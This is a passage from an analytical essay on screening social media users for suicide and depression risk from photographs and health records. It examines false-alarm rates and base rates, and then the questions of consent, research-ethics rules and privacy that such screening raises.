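The two countries also measure suicidal thoughts differently. SAMHSA counts serious thoughts, whereas the English interviewers asked whether people had ever thought of taking their life, "even though you would not actually do it", and then when this had last happened. Butt and colleagues point out that most people who have suicidal thoughts or attempt suicide do not go on to die by suicide. In England and Wales, 11.4 people in every 100,000 died by suicide in 2023. At that rate, with the same sensitivity and specificity, about one flag in 2,900 would be for someone who died by suicide within the year.

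Surveys also miss people who don't disclose suicidal thoughts. The English figures in the table come from face-to-face interviews, and people generally report more when they type their answers into a laptop. Some apparent false alarms would therefore be people at risk who had not said so. Most flags would still be wrong, though. If the true base rate were 2% when a survey found 1%, the share of correct flags would rise from 3% to about 6%.

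### Predictions from medical records

If photographs are poor evidence, models with better information should raise fewer false alarms. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or self-harm. The models drew mainly on health records, insurance claims and national registers, and none used photographs. The review included only studies that checked predictions against deaths by suicide or hospital treatment for self-harm, not people's own reports.

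In studies that followed whole groups of people, the models for suicide had a pooled sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 95%. With a base rate of 0.7%, 6% of their flags were right. The models for self-harm had a sensitivity of 46% and a specificity of 95%, and 17% of their flags were right with a base rate of 2.1%. The likelihood ratios ranged from 6.5 to 9.9, two or three times that of the photograph model. Even so, the reviewers calculated that if a model with a ratio of 10 were used to predict suicide in the general population over a year, only 0.1% of its flags would be right.

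The review helps explain why published results can look so much better than this. Some studies start with people who have harmed themselves and add a comparison group, often of equal size. When the groups are equal, half the sample is at risk, which inflates the positive predictive value. This design also tends to overstate accuracy. For self-harm, such studies had a pooled AUC of 0.93 and a sensitivity of 82%, compared with 0.80 and 46% for studies that followed whole groups. Badian and colleagues did not fix the proportion of at-risk people in their sample, but it was also unusually high.

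Spittal and colleagues concluded that the algorithms are too inaccurate to be used for finding people at risk or deciding who should get treatment. The algorithms did no better than the questionnaires and scales that clinicians have used for decades, and they classed more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died as low risk. The reviewers judged that the algorithms met one of 12 accepted principles for a medical screening programme and partly met another. They rated only three of the 53 underlying studies as having a low risk of bias, so confidence in those studies should be limited.

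A more hopeful review, *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (2025), identified five models that predicted well when tested on people other than those used to build them (external validation). It also criticised researchers for producing too many unvalidated models. The two reviews can both be right, because a model can rank people well, and so have a good AUC, even when most of the people near the top of its ranking never come to harm.

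### Moving the cut-off

An engineer who saw 169,000 false alarms would probably raise the cut-off. For half the flags to be right, false alarms must not outnumber correct flags. At a base rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 0.515, that means a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% (0.515 × 0.01 / 0.99), or a specificity of about 99.5%. The photograph model's false-alarm rate would have to fall by a factor of 33.

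Raising the cut-off cannot achieve this, because it also lowers sensitivity. If the scores of people at risk and of everyone else form two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.72 puts the centres of the curves 0.82 standard deviations apart, which matches the separation Badian and colleagues report. At the published specificity, this approximation gives a sensitivity of 45%, a little below the actual 51.5%. At a specificity of 99.5%, it gives a sensitivity of 4%. In the population of one million, the model would then flag about 400 of the 10,000 people at risk and raise 4,950 false alarms, so about 7% of its flags would be right.

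Better models would help, but less than one might hope. The table uses the same approximation and a base rate of 1%.

| AUC | Sensitivity at 95% specificity | Share of flags right | Sensitivity at 99.5% specificity | Share of flags right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 21% | 4% | 4% | 7% |
| 0.86 | 45% | 8% | 15% | 23% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 13% | 40% | 45% |

The two higher values come from research discussed in *A Picture May Be Worth a Thousand Lives*, a 2023 preprint by Badian, Ophir and colleagues. Ramírez-Cifuentes and colleagues raised a text-based model's score from 0.81 to 0.86 by adding images. The 0.95 is the top of the range in reviews of machine-learning studies. Badian and colleagues warn that such scores are probably inflated, because most of the studies classed people as suicidal if they had posted explicitly suicidal text, and the models could read that same text. Even if 0.95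 were accurate, more than half of the flags would be wrong, and at that cut-off the system would miss six in ten people at risk.

Published models show the same trade-off. *Machine learning–based prediction of suicide attempts among adolescents* reports that the best of its three models had an AUC of 0.867. At a cut-off that gave a specificity of 97.8%, the model had a sensitivity of 30%, and 27% of its flags were right. These figures imply that just under 3% of the adolescents had attempted suicide. In the review by Spittal and colleagues, a model from a Canadian study of suicide had a likelihood ratio of 99.5 and a sensitivity of 8.3%. At a base rate of 1%, half of its flags would be right.

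Lowering the cut-off would miss fewer people at risk but raise more false alarms. On the bell-curve estimate, a photograph model set to catch 90% of people at risk would flag about 680,000 of the million users, and 1.3% of the flags would be right.

A cut-off that works well in one setting can also work badly in another. Badian and colleagues chose theirs to maximise the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, while keeping sensitivity between 0.45 and 0.55. Since positive predictive value depends on the base rate, the best cut-off for a sample with 10.9% at high risk is not the best for a population with 1%. In *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?*, Shelat, Salvi and colleagues (2026) describe a subtler problem with cut-offs in a system that assesses suicide risk from written posts. They had set the cut-offs using the scores of single models, but the finished system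 averaged several models, which narrowed the range of scores and made the cut-offs wrong. Correcting them improved the finished system's detection of clinical risk factors more than any other change, and the researchers' usual tests could not have revealed the fault. A platform would have to check for this each time it updated its models.

### Scanning the same person again

The calculation so far assumes that the system checks each person once. A platform would more likely check continually, which gives it many chances to be wrong about the same user.

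Suppose the photograph model ran every month and its errors were independent from month to month. The chance that someone who is not at risk gets through a year without a flag is 0.829¹², or about 11%. The other 89% would receive at least one false alarm. Nearly everyone at risk would also be flagged at some point, so only about 1.1% of the people flagged during the year would be at risk, compared with 1% of all users. Even with a specificity of 99.5%, weekly checks would flag about 23% of the people not at risk over a year.

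Errors in repeated scans are not independent. Someone who photographs city streets at night will get a high score every month. The photograph model also averages a year of pictures, so two scans a month apart share eleven months of pictures. If the errors never changed, repeated scanning would add no new false alarms, but it would flag the same 17% of people each time. The true result would lie somewhere between that case and full independence, and nobody has measured where. Systems that judge single posts are probably closer to independence than the photograph model, because each new post is another chance for a misunderstanding.

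Requiring two flags before acting would be of limited help for the same reason. If the errors were independent, two flags would multiply the odds of risk by nine, and about 8% of the people flagged twice would be at risk. If the second flag has the same cause as the first, it adds no information. A platform could instead track whom a reviewer had already cleared, but that would mean keeping a record of everyone it had once suspected of being suicidal.

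### When acting on a flag is worth it

A low positive predictive value does not by itself prove that acting on flags is wrong. People accept many false fire alarms because leaving a building is a small inconvenience and a fire can kill. The comparison can be made precise. Let B be the benefit of responding to a correct flag and H the harm of responding to a wrong one, both measured against doing nothing. If p is the chance that a flag is right, responding brings an average gain of p × B and an average loss of (1 − p) × H. The gain exceeds the loss when

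p > H / (H + B)

If about 3% of flags are right, there are about 33 false alarms for every correct flag. For flagging to do as much good as harm, the benefit of a correct flag must then be about 33 times the harm of a false alarm. The benefit must be about six times the harm if the base rate is 5%, and about 66 times if it is 0.5%.

A factor of 33 is harder to reach than it may look, even when the harm is only an awkward message. B is the benefit of the response, and most people with suicidal thoughts would survive without one. If a response prevented one death for every 1,000 people correctly flagged, the life-saving benefit per correct flag would be a thousandth of the value of a life. Any harm the response does to people who really are at risk, such as a frightening visit from the police, reduces B further.

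The average risk among flagged users also overstates the risk for those nearest the cut-off, because they have the lowest scores. On the bell-curve estimate, a user just above the photograph model's published cut-off has a risk of about 1.5%, half the average for flagged users. Responding to that user is worthwhile only if the benefit is at least about 64 times the harm, so an organisation that applied the rule to the average risk would flag too many people.

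Reviewing flags also takes staff time, whether or not the flags are correct. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each of 174,000 flags, the work would take 29,000 hours. Shelat and colleagues recount a similar argument from the organisers of a series of research competitions on suicide risk in online posts, who objected that simple yes-or-no flags pick out more people than anyone has the capacity to help.

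### Cheap and gentle responses

Defenders of screening reply that a platform could show a flagged user a helpline number or ask how they are, rather than send the police. If that does almost no harm, even a 3% chance that the flag is right may be enough to justify it.

The reply applies the rule correctly, but the same rule could also justify sending the message to people the model does not flag. About 0.6% of the roughly 826,000 people in that group would be at risk. If the message's benefit to someone at risk is more than about 169 times its harm to someone who is not, it is worth sending to them too, and the platform should show it to everyone without analysing anybody's photographs. If the benefit is less than 33 times the harm, it does not justify the 33 false alarms for each correct flag, and the platform should not send the message even to flagged users. The model is useful only between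 those two limits.

Some responses may well fall into that range. Spittal and colleagues cite a simulation in which contacting patients and following up with them could be cost-effective if the test that selected them had a sensitivity of at least 17% at a specificity of 95%. Cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured talking treatment, needed a sensitivity of at least 36%. On the bell-curve estimate, the photograph model would reach about 21%, which is enough for follow-up contact but not for therapy. This is weak support for scanning a platform, because the simulation was about allocating health care, where a service exists to provide the follow-up, and because cost-effectiveness does not include what people lose when a company guesses at their state of mind. Spittal and colleagues add that a test with such low sensitivity misses more people who need help than it finds. For people treated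 in hospital for self-harm, they recommend assessing everyone's needs instead of sorting patients by predicted risk.

The best case for a gentle response is as a second test rather than a form of help. Suppose a platform asked all the flagged users to fill in a questionnaire with a sensitivity and specificity of 85%, as the PHQ-9 has for depression. If everyone answered and the questionnaire's errors were independent of the model's, about 4,400 people at risk and 25,400 others would remain flagged, and the share of correct flags would rise from 3% to about 15%. But the people most determined to hide their thoughts would be the least likely to answer, and 169,000 people who were not at risk would have received an unexpected question about suicide or depression. Later sections consider how much that would matter to them, since H covers lost trust and privacy as well as distress.

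### Risk that changes by the hour

Another objection is that "false positive" is too crude a term for something as changeable as suicidal thinking. In the screenshot study by Jacobucci and colleagues, many participants' answers rose and fell from one questionnaire to the next. On this view, a flag may look mistaken only because the person was in danger the night before and is well when a reviewer calls.

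A false-alarm rate means little until researchers say which event, over what period, counts as being at risk. In England, 25.2% of adults have had thoughts of taking their own life at some time. If the photograph model's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, half of its flags would be right if those thoughts counted as being at risk, but 3% would be right if being at risk meant having attempted suicide in the past year. A company could therefore report either figure for the same software, and the definition that makes its flags look accurate would be of little use to someone deciding whether to call the police tonight.

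The definition of a correct flag should depend on the response it triggers. If the response is a helpline message, a flag might reasonably count as correct when the person has had serious thoughts of suicide in recent months. A wellness check is justified by danger within hours and does little for someone who was in danger last month.

One person who comes to no harm doesn't prove a 3% risk estimate wrong. Researchers can only check such estimates across groups, by seeing whether about 30 of every 1,000 people with a score of 3% turn out to be at risk. Badian and colleagues did a version of this check and found an average gap of about four percentage points between predicted and actual rates, which they considered close to perfect. That gap may be tolerable in a sample with 10.9% at high risk, but it is four times the base rate in a population where 1% are at risk. Replacing flags with scores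 therefore doesn't avoid the problem, and someone still has to decide which scores call for a response.

Predicting risk over shorter periods, to account for how it changes, makes a larger share of flags wrong because fewer people are at risk in a short period than in a long one. Spittal and colleagues note that 6.5% of patients harm themselves within a year of leaving a psychiatric hospital, but only 2.1% within four weeks. The drop is much steeper in the general population when the period is a single day. If 0.9% of adults attempt suicide in a year, about 25 in a million do so on an average day. A daily scan of a million adults with the photograph model's sensitivity and specificity would flag 13 of those 25, along with about 171,000 other people.

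## Consent to posting, to research and to being assessed

A daily scan of a million adults would assess people who had agreed, at most, to post some pictures. A woman who shares photographs of her birthday dinner may be willing to let a university study them and still object to anyone working out from them whether she is depressed. Or she may accept a depression score as part of a study and be appalled when a stranger messages her about it. She can give or withhold four separate permissions:

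1. to show a picture to an audience
2. to let researchers study it
3. to have her mental health assessed from it
4. to be contacted about the result

Many people who agreed to take part in research have refused to let researchers see their posts. *Instagram photos reveal predictive markers of depression* reports that 221 of the 509 people who began the survey (43%) refused to share their Instagram data, even after repeated guarantees of privacy. They had volunteered for a survey about mental health, so people in general might refuse more often. Some may have objected less to being assessed than to logging in through the researchers' app or handing over their whole posting history. Badian and colleagues recruited 2,685 people, of whom 462 gave no working Facebook ID, but they do not say how many of the 462 were refusing.

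A German study shows that people can be willing to answer a researcher's questions about suicide without wanting the help offered with them. For *Can acute suicidality be predicted by Instagram data?*, Brown, Bendig and colleagues (2019) sent Instagram messages to 100 randomly chosen users who had posted under hashtags associated with self-injury. Sixty-four agreed to an interview by chat, and 59 finished it. The researchers analysed the 52 who had ever had suicidal thoughts, most of them aged 16 or 17, and 25 of these were having such thoughts that day. The researchers gave emergency numbers to those with current suicidal thoughts and offered them a conversation with a trained psychotherapist, by phone or on Instagram. Nobody accepted the conversation. Some may already have had a therapist, and others may not have wanted one who had found them through a hashtag.

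*Deep neural networks detect suicide risk from textual facebook posts* (Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues, 2020) reports that volunteers whose questionnaire answers showed suicide risk received a letter that listed mental health services and encouraged them to seek help. Badian and colleagues later analysed photographs from the same group of volunteers. The letter responded to the volunteers' own answers. Neither photograph study describes telling anyone what the model had predicted, so they provide no evidence about how people would take that news.

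### What users say about being assessed

The most useful figures on attitudes come from Britain. *Public Opinions on Using Social Media Content to Identify Users With Depression* (Ford, Curlewis and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 183 social media users about software that would detect depression from Facebook content, so that charities could show their adverts to people who might need them. Respondents were asked to answer the key questions as if the technique worked well.

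| Group | Supports the idea | Would consent for own content | Comfortable without explicit consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60% | 44% | 15% |
| Aged 16 to 24 (24 people) | 85% | 70% | 20% |
| Aged 35 to 44 (51 people) | 52% | 32% | 11% |
| Previous depression (114 people) | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| No previous depression (69 people) | 66% | 53% | 15% |

Even for a purpose as mild as charity advertising, fewer than half of respondents would have agreed to an analysis of their own posts, and about one in seven would have been comfortable with it if nobody asked them. People who had experienced depression were less willing than others, though the difference was not statistically significant. If it is real, the people the software was meant to find would be the least likely to agree to its use.

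Respondents also rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). "I would be worried about my privacy" averaged 3.91, and the statement that the benefit to society outweighed the risk to their privacy averaged 2.73. One sentence of the abstract reverses this result. Respondents disliked the idea of a human analysing their posts (2.25) even more than the idea of an algorithm doing it (2.68). This is awkward for platforms, since human review is the usual way to catch a system's mistakes before anyone acts on them.

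The sample was small, and Ford and colleagues recruited it partly through mental health charities. The survey was also open in March 2018, when news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook data. Attitudes may have changed since. The questions were about Facebook content in general, not photographs.

For *#BeSeen* (2024), Dekel, Marchant and colleagues interviewed 27 people aged 16 to 24 in Wales and England in 2021. Sixteen were refugees or asylum seekers and 11 had a history of self-harm. Most were happy for researchers to use their posts but wanted to be asked, even about public posts. About a third, none of whom had harmed themselves, favoured using self-harm images in research. Another third, all with a history of self-harm, thought it a breach of privacy, and the rest said it depended on the purpose. None of the 27 had posted such an image, so they were judging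 the use of other people's pictures.

The interviewees trusted the National Health Service and universities most, and few trusted companies such as Google or Facebook. The refugees and asylum seekers also tended to say they trusted the government, but Dekel and colleagues suspected that some felt obliged to say so. People who depend on an institution may not feel free to refuse it, so the consent it collects from them may not be voluntary.

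Other evidence suggests that people worry much less about academic research. *Addendum* (Jaiswal, Shah and colleagues, 2024), a published revision of their study of autism on Twitter, cites a survey in which 84% of respondents had little or no concern about universities using their Twitter posts. The platforms, samples and questions differed, so the contrast with the 15% in Ford's survey is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that people see being studied and being assessed as different things.

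### How public the photographs are

A common reply is that nobody needs permission because the photographs are public. This argument assumes that the photographs are public, that anyone may study public material without asking, and that estimating someone's mental health from a photograph is just a way of studying the photograph.

The research used photographs that volunteers had agreed to share, which were not public in any ordinary sense. Badian and colleagues conclude that "publicly available images" can predict suicide risk, but their images came from people who had signed a consent form and authorised an app to download a year of Facebook activity. Reece and Danforth's volunteers also had to log in to share theirs. Neither study shows how well a model would do with only the pictures that strangers can see, which may well be more cheerful.

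Most Facebook users in Ford's survey posted only to friends. Of the 183 respondents, 161 shared news about their lives only with friends, and 11 shared it publicly. 138 described their state of mind only to friends, and 21 did so publicly. A platform can analyse friends-only pictures as easily as public ones, so it cannot defend scanning all its users' pictures by arguing that they are public.

One woman whom Dekel and colleagues interviewed chose carefully who could see her pictures and regarded those she posted to friends as private. She said it would feel like a betrayal if researchers got hold of them, because one of her friends must have passed them on.

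Some people post publicly on purpose, and others do so by mistake. HHS, the US health department, publishes advice on using such posts in research, which its advisory committee on human research approved in 2013. The committee said that an expectation of privacy has to be reasonable, and that someone who posts information on an open site can hardly expect nobody to record it. But it added that people who misjudged their audience might never have posted the material if they had known who could see it, and that the principle of beneficence, the duty to avoid harm and do good, may justify more caution than the rules require.

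### What research ethics rules exempt

In the United States, most of these rules are in the Common Rule, the federal regulations on research with people. Universities apply them through institutional review boards, which review such research in advance. The relevant exemption covers studies that reuse information collected for another purpose. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *Exempt Criteria 45 CFR 46.104(d)(4)*, researchers can reuse identifiable private information without consent if it is publicly available. They also need no consent if they record it so that nobody can readily identify the people, do not contact them and do not try to re-identify them.

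Advarra's *Differentiating “Public” and “Private” Internet Spaces in IRB Review* (2020) points out that the exemption for public information "puts no constraints" on the type of information, so it can cover sensitive, stigmatising or embarrassing material. Universities limit the exemption mainly through their definition of "public". Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Research Using Publicly Available Data* (2022) defines data as publicly available if anyone can access them without special permissions or privileges. A friends-only Facebook photograph does not qualify, because seeing it requires the user's permission. UMBC's *Use of Publicly Available OR Identifiable Private Sources of Information* page asks researchers to contact the university's ethics office if merging several public datasets could make people easier to identify.

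The second premise is partly true, because a researcher in the United States can often study open accounts without asking anyone, even to look for signs of depression. But an exemption from the regulations doesn't mean the research is harmless, and the 2013 committee paper invites review boards to consider looking at sensitive studies that are technically exempt. HHS's *SACHRP Recommendations* describes such papers as advisory, not official policy, but they still have some influence. The CITI Program, which trains people in research ethics, cited the 2013 paper in material prepared in May 2026.

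The exemption gives little support to anyone who wants to act on a score. Researchers who rely on anonymised records must not contact the people in them, even if a flag looks urgent. That condition does not apply to public data, but a researcher who wrote to a user about the result would be interacting with that person, not just reusing information. A company that scans its users in order to intervene is not doing the kind of study regulators wrote the exemption for.

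### Whether a score is new information

Everyone in a street can see when a neighbour leaves the house. Someone who writes down the times for a year could work out that he has lost his job, even if he never told anyone. Similarly, a depression score built from a year of a user's pictures can reveal something that friends could not have seen in any single picture.

The Common Rule offers some support for treating the score as new information. Under the version the 2013 committee discussed, a person became a research subject if an investigator obtained identifiable private information about them. UNC's *Final (Revised) Common Rule* gives the current wording, which also covers an investigator who uses, studies, analyses or "generates" such information. A depression score attached to a name is certainly generated, but it is less clear whether it counts as private information. The definition's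 examples are behaviour that people expect nobody to observe and information they supply for a particular purpose, and a score is neither.

All research on public data produces conclusions that were not in the data, so requiring consent for every conclusion would make the consent exemption for public data useless. But most research produces conclusions about groups. "People with depression post slightly greyer pictures" is not about anybody in particular, whereas "this user is probably depressed" is about one person, who may be harmed by it whether or not it is true. A study needs individual scores only to check its model, but a platform needs them in order to act, so it cannot rely on the comparison with ordinary research.

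One respondent to Ford and colleagues' survey made a different objection, that friends and family already analyse people's posts and step in when they are worried. They do, and most people would want them to. But the user chose those friends as an audience. They are judging someone they know rather than a million strangers, and they know enough to ask whether the gloomy pictures come from a new hobby.

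### When researchers did not ask again

Badian and colleagues analysed pictures from volunteers whom Ophir and colleagues had recruited in 2018. Each volunteer had given a one-off authorisation to download up to a year of posts, and the 2023 study of their images describes no new request for consent. An ethics committee at the Technion, an Israeli university, approved its procedures, and the reuse is fairly easy to defend, since the participants had joined a study of suicide risk and had already filled in eight psychological questionnaires. But the image model CLIP dates from 2021, and nobody who signed the form in 2018 could have known what software would be able to do with their pictures three years later. Each new model may be able to extract more from the same stored pictures, so consent to research on "Facebook activity" permits more over time without the person doing anything.

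Brown and colleagues sought consent for interviews but not for collecting pictures. Every hour for four weeks in April 2016, they downloaded all pictures and accounts associated with 16 German hashtags. They then invited 100 of the users to be interviewed. The 36 who did not agree were already in the dataset.

Jaiswal and colleagues trained models on 6.5 million tweets to distinguish autistic users from others by their writing, not their photographs. Many of the tweets came from people who used the hashtag #ActuallyAutistic, an imperfect sign of who was autistic. In the 2024 revision of their paper, they reported that they had deleted the data and the models because they had not obtained explicit consent. They warned that insurers, universities or governments could misuse such a model, and urged other researchers to pause work on predicting autism from social media. The deletion protected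 users from misuse of those files, but it could not give them the choice they should have had earlier, and others can still learn from the published method that the idea works.

Researchers sometimes argue that asking for consent would do more harm than not asking. Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026), in *What Parents Can See*, analysed 1,628 Reddit posts about young people's use of AI companions, chatbots designed for friendship or romance. Their ethics board approved the study, and they did not seek consent. They explain that there were too many posters to ask, and that asking would have meant contacting people, many of them minors, about sensitive disclosures. This is a fair reason not to contact people, since an unexpected message can frighten someone who had forgotten the post, but it does not show that they would have agreed. Brown and colleagues did write to vulnerable teenagers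 for consent, and about two thirds gave it.

Berkane and colleagues paraphrased every quotation and withheld the labels they had given each post, to avoid making it easier to profile individual teenagers. But they released the posts' identifiers so that other researchers can rebuild the collection. They labelled all 1,628 posts with a commercial language model for $9.46 and printed the instructions they gave it. Anyone who rebuilt the collection could produce similar labels for about the same price, so withholding them gives the teenagers only modest protection.

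### People in other people's photographs

Even a user who consented to everything could not consent for the other people in their photographs, whose faces are part of the evidence. Badian and colleagues' captions covered the mood of the people in a picture and how they were related, and no step checked that a person pictured alone was the user.

Consent is a particular problem for children in the photographs. Ophir and colleagues recruited only adults, so apart from users' own childhood pictures, every child pictured was someone else. If a father posts a picture of his crying toddler, the toddler's expression goes into the father's average for "a photo of a sad person". The child's face becomes evidence about the father, though neither the child nor anyone acting for the child has agreed to that. Reece and Danforth's model also counted likes and comments, so friends contributed data without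 appearing in a picture.

Research ethics has only partly dealt with this. *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), by the same US advisory committee, SACHRP, accepts that research can expose bystanders to significant risks. According to an earlier article, *Third-party status gets further revision*, review boards should consider treating bystanders as research subjects when a project collects a lot of identified private information about them. The board should weigh the amount and sensitivity of that information and whether it could cause harm.

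On those criteria, a guest in one birthday picture hardly counts, but a husband who appears in a hundred pictures in a year is harder to dismiss, because the software has estimated his mood a hundred times. In the study, the researchers gave him some protection by averaging all the estimates into a score for his wife and producing none for him. But he probably has his own account, and a platform could combine his wife's pictures with his friends' and assess him from photographs he never posted.

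Asking everyone who appears in 177,220 pictures for consent would be impossible. A developer could instead leave out the captions about people and keep those about brightness, content and general feeling, or use only pictures that the user had confirmed as self-portraits. Because family, friends and group selfies were among the features that still distinguished high-risk users in the joint regression, either restriction would probably make the model worse, though nobody has reported by how much.

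Screenshots are even more intrusive. Participants in the study by Jacobucci and colleagues agreed to let researchers capture what they saw and typed on their phones, which would include messages from people who had not consented.

### Children and teenagers

Researchers studying minors are normally expected to get a parent's permission as well as the young person's agreement. Studies of distress online do not always get both. Brown and colleagues took consent from the teenagers themselves and required them to state that they were over 16, which an anonymous user could easily lie about. Berkane and colleagues asked neither teenagers nor parents for consent.

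Asking a parent for consent is not always good for the teenager. A parent who is asked for permission to assess a 15-year-old for depression learns that someone thinks the teenager may be depressed, and may also learn about habits the teenager had kept private. In Berkane and colleagues' data, which concerned chatbots and not photographs, 31% of posts in teenagers' forums mentioned using AI for emotional support or advice, compared with 19% in parents' forums. Some teenagers wrote that they told a chatbot things they did not tell their parents. If an assessment needed a parent's approval and the parent then received the result, teenagers like these might stop posting anything honest.

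But leaving parents out is not obviously better, because a 13-year-old may not understand what a risk score is or who might see it. A reasonable arrangement would always require the teenager's own agreement, and for younger children it would also require a parent's permission. It should also settle beforehand who would be told if a teenager is flagged. Meta's alerts, for instance, go to parents who use its supervision tools, and a teenager's agreement to chat with the company's AI could hardly count as agreement to have their parents alerted.

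Young people do not seem opposed to having their content analysed. In Ford's survey, 70% of those aged 16 to 24 would have consented to this and 20% would have been comfortable without being asked. These figures are rough because they come from 24 people, but the interviews by Dekel and colleagues suggest the same.

### Terms of service and opt-outs

In research, consent means that people know what will happen, can refuse without losing something unrelated, and can change their minds. Terms of service meet these conditions poorly, though a platform might cite them as its users' permission. Dekel and colleagues describe them as vague, long and complicated, and note that most users do not read them in full. Users typically accept them when opening an account, perhaps years before anyone builds a model, and refusing means giving up the account.

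Ford's results are direct evidence that people can accept a platform's terms without agreeing to be analysed for depression. All the respondents used social media, so they had presumably accepted some platform's terms, yet 133 of the 157 who answered were not comfortable with being analysed for depression without their explicit consent. One respondent, however, called the analysis a great idea because everybody was already being targeted with everything else.

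Terms of service can still usefully restrict how photographs are used. The 2013 committee paper advises researchers to treat information as private if a site's terms or privacy policy indicate that it is. A company's promise not to use photographs for health assessment should therefore count for a lot, even though a clause allowing it should count for little.

An opt-out setting is an improvement because it lets users refuse, but it works only for those who know the system exists and can find the setting. A platform with an opt-out would therefore still assess most of the people who would have refused if asked.

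The case for an opt-out is that an opt-in, which includes only people who say yes, would miss many people at risk. In Ford's survey, 43.9% said they would consent. Suppose the same share of a million users opted in, 1% of users were at risk, people at risk opted in as often as others, and the photograph model performed as in its study. The model would then correctly flag about 2,260 people, compared with 5,150 if all million were assessed, and raise about 74,000 false alarms, compared with 169,000. The opt-in would leave about 2,900 more people at risk without a flag and spare about 95,000 others a false alarm. In both cases 3% of flags would be correct, but with an opt-in the false alarms would go only to people who had accepted that possibility.

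Real opt-in rates would probably be lower, since agreeing in a survey takes less effort than changing a setting. A platform could avoid relying on inertia in either direction by asking every user a plain yes-or-no question and treating no answer as a no. It should also ask separately about assessment and about contact. An opt-out may be enough for a helpline number that appears on the user's own screen, but a call to the police or a message to a parent needs an explicit yes, except where there is separate evidence of an emergency. Whatever the system, a refusal must not itself count as a warning sign, or refusing would be pointless. (In law, consent is only one of several possible grounds for handling health data.)

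### Consent in a crisis

The research suggests that suicidal people can usually give consent, though some people would argue that they are in no state to do so and that consent is therefore the wrong test. Of the 1,002 people in Ophir and colleagues' final sample, 132 were at high risk of suicide, and all had read and signed a consent form. Twenty-five of Brown and colleagues' interviewees were having suicidal thoughts on the day they took part. The 79 adults in the screenshot study had all had recent suicidal thoughts or behaviours, and they understood the study well enough to have their phones recorded for weeks. But these people were all well enough to join a study, so they are poor evidence about someone in an acute crisis, who may be unable to weigh anything up.

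A photograph model cannot establish that someone is in an emergency, so a platform cannot skip consent on the same grounds as rescuers, who act without permission in emergencies with few objections. At a base rate of 1%, about 97% of the people the model flagged would not be at risk, and their ability to decide for themselves would not be in doubt. The emergency argument is also circular, because the platform would have to assess everyone without consent to find out which users were in crisis.

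Consent to posting is also weaker when a person is in crisis. One of the young men whom Dekel and colleagues interviewed said that self-harm images came from "someone in a moment of vulnerability", who would not want them broadcast even as a statistic, although he also thought that posting them online meant they were not a secret. A person may regret such a post the next morning, but if a system has already drawn a conclusion from it, the person cannot undo that. This is less of a problem with ordinary photographs, because most people post them when calm, though someone with depression may be low for months.

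The best time to ask for consent is when people are well. A user could decide in advance whether to be assessed and what should happen after a flag, such as a helpline number, a message to a named friend or nothing. But someone who agreed in March to be contacted may angrily withdraw in November, just when the agreement was meant to apply. If the platform honours the withdrawal, the advance agreement achieves little, and if it doesn't, the user loses the right to change their mind. The problem is smaller when the agreed response is mild and comes from someone the user chose. Of the 44 people who answered the question in Ford's survey, 31 said they appreciated support from friends on social media when they were feeling low.

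## What an inference reveals, and where it can travel

The result of an assessment can still affect someone who agreed to it, because another party now holds an estimate of her mental health. Privacy here means control over a health estimate that a person never disclosed: whether anyone makes it, who sees it and what they do with it. Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, adopt Andrei Marmor's broader view that privacy protects our interest in reasonable control over how we present ourselves to different people. A woman who posts cheerful pictures while she is seeing a therapist has chosen what her friends see. A depression score inferred from those pictures overrides her choice, even if nobody has broken into her accounts.

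### Whether permission to look covers what a viewer works out

In 2014 the Samaritans, a charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline in the UK and Ireland, launched a web app called Radar. It scanned the public tweets of everyone a user followed and alerted the user when one of them seemed to be struggling. Radar did not inform the people it monitored or ask for their consent. The charity said user privacy was not an issue because all the tweets were public. Members of the public started a petition within days, and the charity shut the app down nine days after launch. Radar analysed text, not photographs, and sent its alerts to followers, who could be friends, colleagues or people with a grudge.

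Rumbold and Wilson use Radar to challenge a view they trace to the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, that people can waive their right to privacy over a picture by accident, for instance by leaving it where others can hardly avoid seeing it. On that view, they would also waive their right over whatever a viewer could infer from the picture. A high-school photograph might show which school someone attended, how happy they were and who their friends were. Rumbold and Wilson accept that people can waive this right, but not unintentionally. They argue that a person keeps a right over anything she did not realise others could infer and would not have wanted to make public.

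*Inferences and the Right to Privacy* sets out the opposite rule, the Inference Principle, under which someone who waives privacy over a piece of information also waives it over whatever others infer from it. This rule is attractive in practice because nobody can stop a friend from noticing that a picture looks sad. A practical weakness of Rumbold and Wilson's account is that it depends on what the uploader knew, so people would have less protection against a practice as it became better known. If a platform announced prominently that it estimated depression from photographs, users who kept posting would seem to have waived their right, even if all their friends were on that platform and they felt they could not leave.

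### Contextual integrity

*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, meaning flow that follows the legitimate norms of its social setting. Helen Nissenbaum's theory, called contextual integrity, does not depend on what the uploader knew or on whether the information was public. Each norm specifies the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the "transmission principle", which is the condition under which the information is passed on. The table applies these five parameters to predicting suicide risk and depression from users' photographs.

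| | Party picture sent to friends | Symptoms described to a doctor | Depression score from photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The user | The patient | The user |
| Sender | The user | The patient | The company running the model |
| Recipient | Friends | The doctor | Perhaps a reviewer, advertiser or insurer |
| Type of information | What happened at a party | Health | Estimated health |
| Transmission principle | Trust between friends | Medical confidentiality | Terms of service |

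The score contains the same type of information as the conversation with the doctor, but the company obtains it under much looser rules. Nissenbaum compares this to a food chain, in which analysts derive "higher-order" data from "lower-order" data. She rejects the assumption, common among companies, that the rules for the original data also apply to the conclusion. Information about heart disease, for example, is still subject to its own norms even if someone can infer it from body weight and lifestyle. She adds that the revealing conclusion may even be a reason to tighten the rules on the ordinary data.

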